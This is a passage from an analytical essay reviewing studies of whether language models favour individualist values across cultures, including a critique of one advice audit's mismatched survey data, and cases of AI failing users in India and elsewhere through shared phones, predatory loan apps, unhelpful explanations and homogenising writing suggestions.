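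Sun and Wang's design departed from the original in ways that probably made a difference harder to find. Lu and colleagues had not released their test items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones. Their first experiment was meant to cover the original scales of collectivism, but its sample item asks how likely two people in conflict are to get on better in future. A model's answer to that need not show whether it puts the group before the individual. They also told the models to justify each rating, to assume nothing about anyone's cultural background and to give a neutral rating when a scenario lacked detail. According to their summary of the design, the models in the second experiment answered as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu and colleagues had found that a very similar instruction made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones. Sun and Wang also used newer versions of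 GPT and ERNIE.

The replication therefore doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests that a few lines of instruction can remove the effect. Sun and Wang also had the advantage of using 30 to 60 items per task, where Lu and colleagues had used 4 to 12. Asking the same dozen questions 100 times mostly shows how consistently a model answers them. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, show how little repetition can add. They gave twenty models the same 225 scenarios many times, with the models' randomness set to its minimum. Each model produced between about 6,300 and 11,200 answers, but these typically carried no more information than 227 independent ones.

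Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, varied both the model's country of origin and the prompt language. They gave eight tasks to GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, and used an image generator from each country for the drawing tasks. The difference between the American and Chinese systems matched the usual difference between American and East Asian people on seven of 18 measures. The difference between English and Chinese prompts matched it on eight, so neither a model's origin nor the prompt language is a dependable guide to the cultural pattern in its output.

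One of the tasks shows how an average can hide the underlying results. The models had to say which two of three things, such as a seagull, the sky and a dog, belong together. Americans tend to pair the two animals, while East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky. A higher score means more pairings like the seagull and the sky.

| | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |
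| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |

The two models' combined average was nearly the same in both languages (7.10 and 7.04). But GPT-4o shifted in the direction Lu and colleagues would predict, and ERNIE shifted the other way. The American model also gave more "East Asian" answers than the Chinese one in both languages. The study tested only one chatbot from each country, so it can't show whether other American and Chinese models would differ like this. Its task, sorting seagulls, is also quite different from advising a daughter about her marriage.

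Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested models in a way that is closer to ordinary use. They gave eight models 600 questions from an English-language forum about problems with friends, partners, relatives and colleagues. In one condition, the model read and answered the question in one of twelve other languages, and its answer was then translated into English. In the other, it answered in English while playing a native speaker of that language.

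Models playing a native speaker in English used more words about friendship and support than models answering in that speaker's language, but they gave less attention to the other person's feelings and offered fewer concrete steps. When the researchers made the models choose a course of action, those playing a native speaker more often chose confrontation over alternatives such as mediation or compromise. One person asked about a boyfriend who answered every complaint with "I didn't mean to". When answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested a reply expressing the hope that he would not hear the feedback as an attack, but when playing a Korean speaker in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility.

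This is a problem for anyone who uses role-play as an easy substitute for asking in another language, as MIT Sloan recommends to companies that want to understand Chinese customers. Won and Hu did not compare either kind of answer with what Korean speakers would say, so the answer written in Korean is not necessarily more authentic.

Language also affected a health recommendation in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*. ChatGPT-4o read about a friend who might be depressed and rated how likely it was to suggest a therapist. Its average rating was 81 when the key message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. Whether the friend lived in China or the United States made no reliable difference. Someone writing in Chinese might therefore get less encouragement to seek treatment. Some people would see this as cultural sensitivity and others as worse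 advice.

Prompting models in other languages doesn't produce more consistent results. Across 16 languages and 14 political topics, *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of the prompt changed which position a model treated as neutral, but no language consistently leaned one way across topics. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) found that one model's moral judgements varied by language without reproducing the differences between countries. I think language effects exist but depend on the model and the task, so asking in Chinese doesn't guarantee a more Chinese outlook.

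### Are Chinese models different?

Much of the research on models' values uses the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of people's views on family, religion, work and politics. Its seventh wave covered more than 80,000 people in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022. Researchers ask a model the same questions and compare its answers with those of people in each country.

Early results suggested, with some exceptions, that language models' answers were closest to Western values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of five GPT models whose answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country in the prompt brought the later models closer to that country's answers in 71 to 81 per cent of cases, but did not remove the Western default. However, in a study that *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites,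 GPT-4's answers to a questionnaire based on Hofstede's work matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

Most of this work tested American models, so the results could have been due to the companies' nationality. To check, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese models with ten American ones. They used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified, and a 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns. All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a measure where 1 means an identical pattern of answers and 0 means no relation. This gap was 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model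 that it was Chinese, also narrowed the gap only slightly.

This is good evidence that a Chinese developer does not automatically produce a model with a Chinese outlook, even though China's government requires models to reflect socialist values. But answering more like Americans does not have to mean being more individualist. The largest cause of the gap on the moral questionnaire was a set of questions about protecting people from harm, which Americans and the models rated highly and Chinese respondents rated about average. Questions about loyalty and respect for authority are closer to what psychologists mean by collectivism, and leaving them out made the models look even less Chinese. On the World Values Survey, the models, like Americans, rated homosexuality and casual sex as easier to justify, which fits a preference for individual choice. They also answered like Americans in condemning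 corporal punishment and benefit fraud, but those views have little to do with individual choice.

The moral questionnaire also separates Chinese people from Americans poorly, because the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. The models' tilt towards Americans was much larger, however. The study compared the models with only these two nations, so a model that gave answers typical of Swedes would probably have counted as American.

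Some studies find that a model's origin matters. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports that two Chinese models, as a pair, closely reflected Chinese values, while two American models reflected American ones. Qwen matched Chinese values on every dimension, but DeepSeek did not, and was the most indulgent model tested. However, the Chinese models were tested in Chinese and the American ones in English, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the company from that of the language. Research described by PsyPost found political differences between models from different regions, but these don't show whether a model favours individual choice, since it can favour its own country's political figures and still tell a user to marry whom they like.

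Models from the same country can also differ widely. In Didenko and colleagues' tests, each scenario offers two legitimate choices, and one of the two scales runs from obedience to personal freedom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second for freedom whatever role the researchers gave it, while GPT-5, also American, stayed in the bottom quarter. Tunguz (2026) summarises a similar exercise in which *The Economist* gave World Values Survey questions to 25 models. On the survey's map, most fell on the side for self-expression, which includes individualism. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were close together, while two DeepSeek models were far apart.

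The models also appear to hold more information about cultural differences than they use in their default answers. *The Culture Within* examined the numbers that models compute internally when they process the names or descriptions of countries.

*The Culture Within* (2026) reports that where a model represented two countries as similar, people in those countries also tended to give similar survey answers. The correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, compared with 0.25 for geographic distance alone.

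A model's answers to a survey may be a poor guide to what it does for a user. *Break the Checkbox* (2025) found that reordering the options could change a model's answers, and that models' open-ended answers were often closer to those of the culture in question. Didenko and colleagues cite a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with how the same models completed everyday situations in their own words. The typical correlation was 0.04, close to zero. The advice models give is better evidence than their survey answers of whether they favour individual choice.

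### An audit of advice in ten countries

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, posing as users from ten countries. In one dilemma, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In another, an eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Some prompts were in English and others in the user's language, and some included a sentence such as "I am from India."

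Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an "anchor", a World Values Survey figure meant to represent beliefs about the issue in the user's country. The average gap was +0.76, so the advice seemed more individualist than the users' societies. The gap was +1.85 for Nigeria, +0.82 for India and −0.43 for Japan. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models give Western advice to everyone except Japanese users, who get advice based on an outdated stereotype.

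The averages below come from the paper's own tables. The gaps differ from the published ones by up to 0.03 because of rounding.

| User's country | Advice | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.20 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.71 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
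| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.53 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.43 |

These figures don't fit the paper's conclusion very well. The models were more individualist than Americans, by almost as much as the average gap across countries, so "Western" is the wrong word for their advice. The paper singles out the gaps for India and Nigeria, but India's is only the fifth largest, and the advice to Indian users was almost exactly balanced. Japan looks like an exception only because its anchor is so high. Japanese users got nearly the same advice as Mexican and Chinese users.

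### What the anchors measure

The anchors are the weakest part of the audit. The paper says that it rescaled each national average from the full range of possible answers to a range of 1 to 5. Yet several anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which would require every respondent in a country to give the same extreme answer. Although the paper describes these values as genuine floors and ceilings, the rescaling more likely ran from the lowest national average to the highest. In that case, an anchor of 1.00 would mean "lowest of the countries compared" rather than "strongly collectivist", and subtracting it from a judge's score would make no sense.

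The published survey data support this suspicion. Counts in the World Values Survey (2024) give an unweighted American average of 2.92 on question 71, a four-point item used in the audit. The paper's formula converts this to 3.56, but its table lists 4.10, so either the formula or the item differs from the paper's description.

A more serious problem is that four of the audit's five labels for survey questions don't match the World Values Survey's (2024) list of variables. For example, the audit labels question 71 "authority" and uses it for the dilemmas about disobeying parents, managers and doctors, but in the survey's list, question 71 is about confidence in the government.

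| Question | Audit's label | Survey's subject |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender | Confidence in universities |
| 45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

The figures suggest that the data came from the wrong survey questions, not that the right questions were misnumbered. On the supposed divorce anchor, Indians are more accepting than Americans, and South Koreans much more accepting than Germans. On the supposed gender anchor, Germans are more traditional than Nigerians. These results would be very surprising for divorce and women's careers, but are quite possible for respect for authority and confidence in universities. China's 1.00 on question 71 also makes sense if it reflects high reported confidence in the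 government, which is not the same as thinking that a student should obey her parents.

So neither the gap of +0.76 nor the national gaps should be used to measure how far AI advice departs from local values. The largest gap for any dilemma, +1.85 for the wife's career, apparently compares advice about marriage with trust in universities. The large sample does not help, because the 840 comparisons use the wrong quantity.

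### What remains of the audit

The scores for the advice don't depend on the anchors. They averaged about 3.8, on the individualist side of the midpoint, and only the advice to Indian users was close to balanced. One of the AI judges also scored how strongly each answer promoted personal autonomy, and the average was about 4.5 out of 5. If the judges were right, the models do lean towards the individual.

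The models also adjusted to the user's country. The cleanest comparison is Nigeria, because all its prompts were in English. Adding "I am from Nigeria." lowered the average score from 4.17 to 3.77. In the users' own languages, a similar sentence lowered the score by 0.53 for Mexico and 0.45 for China but raised it by 0.17 for Brazil. A third of the "Nigerian" answers came from prompts that didn't mention Nigeria and were identical to those for the United States, so these answers could hardly reflect adaptation to Nigeria.

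When the prompt stated the country, language mattered less, and the models again differed. Claude's answers were slightly more collectivist in the user's language than in English, and Gemini's were slightly more individualist, by 0.14 each. GPT-5.4 showed no reliable difference. These results fit the mixed findings on prompt language better than either side of that dispute.

The scoring is a weak point because no human scored the answers. The two model judges agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.58, and both may share the leanings of the models they were judging. The scoring prompt named the user's country but, as printed, left out the dilemma, so a judge might have scored the same sentence about family differently for an Indian and a German. Reassuringly, answers to identical English prompts scored 4.23 when the scoring prompt gave the user's country as the United States and 4.17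 when it gave Nigeria. Google Translate produced the prompts in other languages, so some differences between countries may also come from awkward or altered wording.

The dilemmas also invite individualist advice. Most of the narrators have already taken a side, though Jeripity Venkata calls the dilemmas symmetric. The student hates the degree "deeply" and feels suffocated. The wife says, "I do not want to give up my career." The person with severe anxiety has a doctor's recommendation to see a therapist and feels a genuine need for help. Even without being individualists, many people in Lagos or Delhi would tell them to see the therapist or keep the job.

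A model that backs whatever the user wants is arguably favouring individual choice, which is what relational critics object to, but that is different from favouring careers over families. Researchers could tell the two apart by pairing dilemmas with reversed versions, which the audit did not do. For example, a woman might want to leave her career to look after her parents, while her husband and friends press her to keep working. A model that supported her would be deferring to her choice, while one that urged her to put her career first would be promoting a particular way of life.

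*Values in the wild*, a 2025 Anthropic study, looked at real conversations with Claude. According to Jeripity Venkata, it covered 308,000 conversations and found that Claude emphasised personal autonomy and individual enablement in about 35 per cent of them. Using real conversations avoids the problem of researchers writing loaded dilemmas. But the 35 per cent figure does not show a mismatch with anyone's values, because users may have asked for help with things they wanted to do for themselves. It would be more informative to know how often Claude raised autonomy when a user had appealed to family duty.

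### More freedom at home than at work

The models did not encourage independence in every situation. When a user wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, all three tended to advise caution. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned this from human resources guides and management forums, whose usual advice to employees is to work through the proper channels.

Didenko and colleagues found a similar contrast without using national anchors. The twenty models they tested, which included Chinese and Russian ones, favoured freedom or secular values in 76 per cent of choices in family scenarios and 58 per cent in work scenarios. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Max, did so in about three quarters of the family scenarios, much like GPT-5. This is the best evidence here that the lean in family matters is not limited to American companies' models.

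The percentages combine two scales, so choosing a secular option counts the same as choosing freedom over obedience. The counted answer was usually the second of the two options, so a model that tends to pick the second option would score too high. That tendency alone would not explain why the same models scored higher on family than on work. No people took the test, so the results cannot show whether the models are more individualist than the public in any country.

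The models' choices also depended on their role. They picked the freer or more secular option 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, 67 per cent when advising and 57 per cent when acting as an agent. A model that approves of a woman's decision to leave her husband might be less willing to book her train ticket. Companies increasingly sell models as agents, so tests of models' opinions may overstate how much the products support individual choice.

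None of the advice studies covers the models released in the autumn of 2026. The newest models in Won and Hu's study are from earlier that year. Successive DeepSeek models differed in their leanings, so a new version of a model may not lean the same way as the old one.

### Text, raters and written principles

Training text is the most popular explanation. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the internet is in English, and Jeripity Venkata points to self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts as sources of individualist advice. Shared training text could explain why Chinese and American models resemble each other. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek.

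But training text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Large developers presumably train on much of the same internet text, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were near opposite ends of Didenko and colleagues' ranking for freedom. Tunguz infers from the scatter of *The Economist*'s results that choices in training matter more than the company's home country. That is plausible, though we can't tell from a scatter plot which choices matter.

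Raters may also contribute to the models' preference for individual choice. Jeripity Venkata says that most raters come from English-speaking, individualist societies and may find answers that affirm autonomy more helpful. If so, preference training with a single pooled score could magnify the majority's view, as in the earlier example of 100 raters. The audit has no data on who the raters were or what they preferred, so this is only a reasonable guess.

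Hu and colleagues found signs that this stage of training can flatten differences of any kind. When they asked ERNIE in English how often it would ideally like to feel various calm and pleasant emotions, it gave the maximum rating every time, which no human population does. They attribute these ratings to training that rewards a relentlessly positive assistant, which may hide any cultural pattern left by the training text.

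The principles that developers write for their models could also matter. Haslett and colleagues note that developers train models to be harmless, which is close to the concern for protecting others that made the models look American. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's principles about autonomy help to explain Claude's score. But GPT-5.4, which OpenAI trained under different rules, scored almost the same. Anthropic also published its January 2026 constitution after it released the version of Claude in the audit, so only earlier principles could have shaped that version. Still, both companies' rules favour the user's autonomy, so they might have had similar effects.

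A developer could separate these causes by giving a model the same dilemmas before and after preference training, then repeating the training with different raters or written principles. Outside researchers can do part of this with models whose weights are public, but not with the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the training data or intermediate versions.

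## What goes wrong when AI built on these assumptions is used elsewhere?

Many AI systems work badly outside the societies that built them, but mistaken ideas about agency or autonomy explain only some of the failures. The clearest such mistake is assuming that a phone, an account or a decision to share data belongs to one person. Other failures that critics blame on culture are due at least as much to missing data, limited schooling or weak regulation. Many people in the Global South also find AI useful, and some value it because it lets them act without involving their families.

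### Data failures and conceptual failures

One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the system would work if the developer had all the local data and infrastructure it needed. If so, the failure came from data or infrastructure. If the system would still go wrong because the designers misunderstood who uses it or what would serve them, the failure is conceptual. Tanzania's road-assessment algorithm, which had learned from smooth foreign roads, is a data failure because local data fixed it without anyone having to change their assumptions about roads or drivers.

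Most language failures are of the same kind. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South*, which summarises the launch of a research network on trustworthy AI, gives the example of a local expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking that was translated as "thrown away water". The mistake could be dangerous, but a model with enough examples of how the language's speakers talk about childbirth would probably not make it. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety filters, the software meant to stop a model giving harmful answers. Developers often design them in English and test them on languages with plentiful data, while many users mix Hindi or Arabic with English.

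*AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an analysis for the news site Rest of World, begins with the industry's fear of losing control of its models. The report found that existing safeguards work less well for some users than for others, according to Jordan News' *The AI Safety Problem That Isn't Getting Enough Attention* (2026). In developing countries, language gaps and cultural differences can turn everyday mistakes into serious harm.

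Those two causes need different remedies. A filter that misses a threat because half of it is in Hindi needs to be trained on more Hindi. But suppose a woman asks a chatbot in perfect English what to do about a violent husband, and the app saves the conversation on a phone that he also uses. The model may have interpreted her question correctly and given excellent advice, but the designers wrongly assumed that only she would read it.

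A company can also have enough data and a sound theory of the self and still neglect its users, if it has no reason to act on what it knows. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, a commentary on Chandran's report, compares AI companies to Facebook in Myanmar. Amnesty International says Facebook's algorithms intensified hatred of the Rohingya before the ethnic cleansing of 2017.

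### One phone, several users

Most phone software is designed for one person who owns a device and uses it alone. *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (Haque, Haider and colleagues, 2019) calls this the Western paradigm of personal computing and argues that it suits South Asia badly, because people there often share phones or use them with someone else's help. In India, women make up 77 per cent of the people who use shared devices, according to a 2023 report that the research organisation IFMR LEAD cites.

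Families share phones for social reasons as well as financial ones, so cheaper phones alone would not end the practice. Researchers who visited Indian households in 2005 and 2006 found families sharing phones even when they owned several. IFMR LEAD describes sharing as a social obligation for women, including those who own a phone. In TARSHI's *On Knowing Too Much*, a researcher who worked with women in rural Punjab reports that they routinely gave their passwords to husbands, children and in-laws, and that locking a phone was acceptable only as protection against people outside the family. A woman who follows the standard advice to keep her passcode secret may therefore have to justify doing so to her husband or in-laws.

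Women who see privacy as something for other people may still want it for themselves. *Privacy is not for me, it's for those rich women* (Sambasivan, Checkley and colleagues, 2018) reports on interviews with women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Some participants thought of privacy as something for the upper classes, or as a Western import like jeans and dating. Yet all the participants, rich and poor, kept some things to themselves on a shared phone, by locking particular apps or deleting content, for instance. About half accepted that others monitored their phones, for example to protect them from viruses or unwanted attention online, while the other half felt coerced.

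The relational critics are right that a design for a single user fits these households badly, but a design that opened everything to the family would fit many of the women even worse. The split resembles self-determination theory's distinction between endorsing a practice and feeling controlled by it, and two women who share the same phone may need different things from it.

### Fairness when one record does not mean one person

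Sharing also distorts the data AI systems learn from. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) interviewed 36 researchers, activists, lawyers and other experts with long experience of marginalised communities or social justice work, and examined AI systems in use in India. They found that statistical tests of fairness nearly always depend on each record corresponding to one person, which is often not the case in India. Women borrow phones, and many people change their numbers or use several SIM cards. When data collectors go door to door, the head of the household, typically a man, often answers for the women, and the collectors record his answers as theirs.

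Collecting more data from a shared phone would not help, because the profile would still combine several people into one. Treating the family as the unit does not always help either. One interviewee pointed out that members of the Hijra community, a marginalised group of intersex and transgender people, may live together in one home. A model whose designers considered only the relationships they recognise, such as those in conventional families, may overlook these residents or flag them as fraudulent.

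Many of the study's other examples are data failures. Middle-class people supply most of the reports in some women's safety apps, and interviewees feared that these users tended to mark areas as unsafe if Muslims, slum residents or Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste order) lived there. Police forces in eight Indian states used a face-recognition service that had adapted a Western model using photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and a poor sample of Indian faces.

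Another problem is that fairness can mean different things in different places. Nearly all the interviewees mentioned reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups. A common standard in AI research, equal opportunity, requires a system to select the same proportion of qualified people from each group. Suppose a university has 100 places and 200 qualified applicants, of whom 20 are Dalits. Equal opportunity would admit half of each group, so 10 Dalits and 90 others, while a 15 per cent reservation would admit 15 Dalits and 85 others.

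| | Qualified applicants | Admitted under equal opportunity | Admitted under a 15 per cent reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalits | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Others | 180 | 90 | 85 |

A developer who tested the second system for equal opportunity would find it biased, because it admits 75 per cent of the qualified Dalits and 47 per cent of the other qualified applicants. A supporter of reservations would reply that so few Dalits qualified because of centuries of exclusion. They disagree about whether fairness is owed only to individuals as they are now or also to groups for what was done to them, and better data wouldn't resolve that. Americans have argued about the same question for decades, so this is a poor example of a purely cultural divide.

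Sambasivan and colleagues warn that making a model's outputs fair by local standards could still be "window dressing". When an automated system stops a family's welfare payments, the family may not know what went wrong or whom to ask, because the local official who used to sort out such problems no longer has a role. The study is useful for identifying mechanisms like this one, but less useful for judging how common they are, because the interviewees were experts describing other people's experiences.

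### Loan apps and the borrower's contacts

Apps that lend small sums within minutes are the best-documented case of individual consent going wrong. For *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), Ramesh, Wang and colleagues interviewed 29 low- or middle-income people who had used such apps, mainly from two states in southern India. The lenders use machine learning to assess people with little or no credit history. They rely partly on data from the borrower's phone instead of bank records, and this data can include location, contacts and text messages about money.

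Borrowers tapped "I agree" without reading the terms, and many felt that someone who needed money had to accept whatever the lender asked. One compared handing over personal data to leaving gold as security for a loan, saying that "digitally we have to pledge all our information". Some lenders did use the data as security. When a borrower fell behind, sometimes by as little as 2,000 rupees (27 dollars), they searched the contact list for the people closest to the borrower and harassed those people. They sent one man's photograph and details of his debt to his friends and family. He lost friends and his job, and attempted suicide.

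A borrower can't consent on behalf of his sister or his employer, so clearer terms would not have solved this. The University of Cape Town's complaint that data about one person affects others applies especially strongly here. By asking only the borrower for consent, the lender treats the contact list as his property, although everyone on it has an interest in how the lender uses it.

The lenders, though, saw borrowers as connected to other people. To collect debts, they relied on those ties and on the shame of losing face. Relationships also counted in credit scoring. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) report that popular lending apps associated good credit with having more than 58 contacts and calling one's parents every day, though a woman who lives with her parents has little reason to phone them. Schmer-Galunder and other critics object that AI treats people as bounded individuals, but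 a company can take full account of people's relationships and use those relationships against them.

The borrowers also had reasons to like being treated as individuals. Many had found it humiliating to ask relatives for money. When one mother asked for help with school fees, her relatives told her to move her child to a free government school. Others had borrowed from local moneylenders, who came to their homes and let the neighbours know. One borrower said that with an app, "no one else will know". A lender that asked for the family's approval out of respect would have taken away the privacy these borrowers valued most.

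Most of them were grateful to the apps and blamed themselves when things went wrong. Ramesh and colleagues think this made it easier for the companies to avoid responsibility, and that it also helped that India's central bank largely ignored the industry until December 2020. A rule against collecting contact lists would have prevented much of the harassment, even if people disagreed about the nature of the self.

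### Explanations designed for one kind of user

Many AI systems are too complicated for their users, or even their developers, to follow. Explainable AI is the attempt to give people an understandable reason for a system's output. The reason usually refers to something inside the system, such as which parts of a photograph most affected its decision. *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2024) calls these explanations internalist and compares them to explaining a bank robbery by the robber's desires. An externalist explanation might refer to his poverty instead.

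Psychologists have found that people in some Asian countries explain behaviour more by circumstances than Americans do. Peters and Carman infer that many people in those countries may want such "externalist" explanations from machines too. In one of their examples, a learning app tells a student that it "thinks" an exercise matches the student's level. Their externalist version says that the exercise matched the level of most users like that student.

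They then reviewed 206 studies, published between 2012 and mid-2022, in which people responded to AI explanations. Eighty-nine per cent focused on internalist explanations, and in 94 per cent the researchers showed no awareness that cultural differences might limit how widely their findings applied. Only 107 studies reported where their participants came from. Of these, 87 included only people from WEIRD societies, yet 63 of those 87 drew conclusions about users or people in general.

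This is strong evidence of a gap in the research, but it doesn't show that existing explanations fail anyone. Peters and Carman acknowledge that none of the 206 studies compared how people respond to internalist and externalist explanations. The psychological findings are also about how people explain other people's behavior. Someone who blames a robbery on poverty may still want to know which part of an X-ray led a machine to diagnose tuberculosis. Some of the proposed alternatives only replace "thinks" with a mention of the machine's task, which may not help users in any country.

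*If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant fieldwork, from rural Uttar Pradesh in northern India. The researchers showed 35 community health workers a mock app for detecting jaundice in newborn babies. The workers were all women and had done the job for 14 years on average, after a few weeks of medical training. Each photographed a doll the researchers had coloured yellow. The app then displayed a diagnosis the researchers had chosen in advance, with two pictures that supposedly explained it. The pictures were simplified versions of the output of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that mark which parts of an image count for or against a prediction.

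All the health workers struggled with the explanations. They thought the marked areas showed where the baby had jaundice, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. Some thought that a row of images showed one baby getting sicker. They also treated the diagnosis as certain. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what the workers knew, they tended to doubt themselves. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of AI training for Indian health workers, reports that Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) found a similar belief that AI was infallible.

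Culture is only one possible cause of these misreadings. Twenty-eight of the 35 women had at most a high-school education, none used a computer, and most had never heard of AI. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear whether care assistants in Ohio with the same schooling would misread the pictures in the same way. Some of the difficulties were also easy to fix with local knowledge. Before the interviews, staff at a partner organisation warned that red means danger in public health messages, so the researchers replaced it with other colours.

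One finding suggests that explanations may rest on the wrong model of the user. LIME and SHAP show which features affected a prediction, which helps someone decide whether to trust the machine. The health workers also wanted explanations that would teach them about jaundice and that they could show to parents, so that the parents would understand the diagnosis and take the baby to a doctor. They already carried illustrated cards for this purpose when they visited pregnant women. One worried that too much detail would make villagers panic. A more accurate jaundice detector would not meet this need, because the explanation has to work in a conversation between a health worker and a frightened family.

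### AI suggestions and Indian writing

The audits of AI advice found that models often lean towards individual choice, but they could not show whether these leanings change what people do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested this for writing, with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country all their lives. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one on a favourite food, one on a favourite public figure, one on a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

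The researchers turned each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning and style, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning that two lists matched. They also trained a simple program to guess from these numbers whether an Indian or an American had written a text.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
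| Correct guesses about the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses about the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Average time per text, Indians | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Average time per text, Americans | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |

The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The result for emails is the most striking, because always guessing the larger group would have correctly identified whether the writer was Indian or American about 55 per cent of the time. The emails mentioned few foods or festivals that could reveal this, so the AI must have affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. Better grammar did not explain the change, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups and the fall among Indians was not statistically reliable.

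AI suggestions shifted Indians' writing towards Americans' more than the reverse. When only the Indians had AI, their texts became more similar to unaided American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with an increase of 0.12 when only the Americans had it. The suggestions also made texts within each country more alike, so some of the effect comes from everyone's writing becoming more uniform. The similarity results are less certain than the statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat nearly 7,000 pairs of texts as independent, although the pairs came from only 118 people.

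Some of the change is easy to see in the texts. One participant writing about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. A participant using AI wrote about gifts, new clothes and a time "filled with happiness and warmth". With AI, biryani was described by its "rich flavors and spices" rather than its regional recipe. The model's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival.

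It is unclear whether the suggestions changed people's choices. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi, while three texts by Indians with AI mentioned it. Christmas was chosen by 3 of 24 Indians without AI and 5 of 36 with it, almost the same proportion. Without AI, 54 per cent chose an Indian public figure, compared with 44 per cent with it, but the groups were too small for this difference to mean much.

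Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that Americans gained more from the tool, but this is true only of the gain per accepted suggestion. Writing time fell by 35 per cent for Indians and 30 per cent for Americans, which is not a reliable difference. Indians accepted more suggestions, and AI supplied about 53 per cent of their text, compared with 42 per cent for Americans. This heavier use may also explain why their style changed more.

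The experiment provides more evidence about style than about autonomy. Participants filled in a questionnaire about ten basic values, and the two nationalities differed reliably on eight of them, but not on self-direction, the value closest to autonomy. The tool's stock phrases included family gatherings, so it didn't make the festival texts more individualist, but it did remove detail about how a particular family celebrates.

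This is largely a problem of defaults, judged by whether better data would fix it. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text provided an Indian context. The researchers propose that writing tools ask users for samples of their own work, which would solve much of the problem. Until tools do this, the people most affected will be those who accept the first suggestion, and the text they publish may be used to train the next model.

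### What people gain from AI

A system built on doubtful assumptions can still be better than what people had before. The borrowers in southern India compared their apps with moneylenders who harassed them at home, and with banks that wanted documents they did not have. Anthony and colleagues note that in Tanzania, where the foreign road algorithms failed, tools that recognise pests in photographs of crops have reportedly saved smallholder farmers 100 million dollars. They add that rural India has, on average, fewer than one doctor for every 1,000 patients. Without an imperfect diagnostic app, a family there may get no diagnosis.

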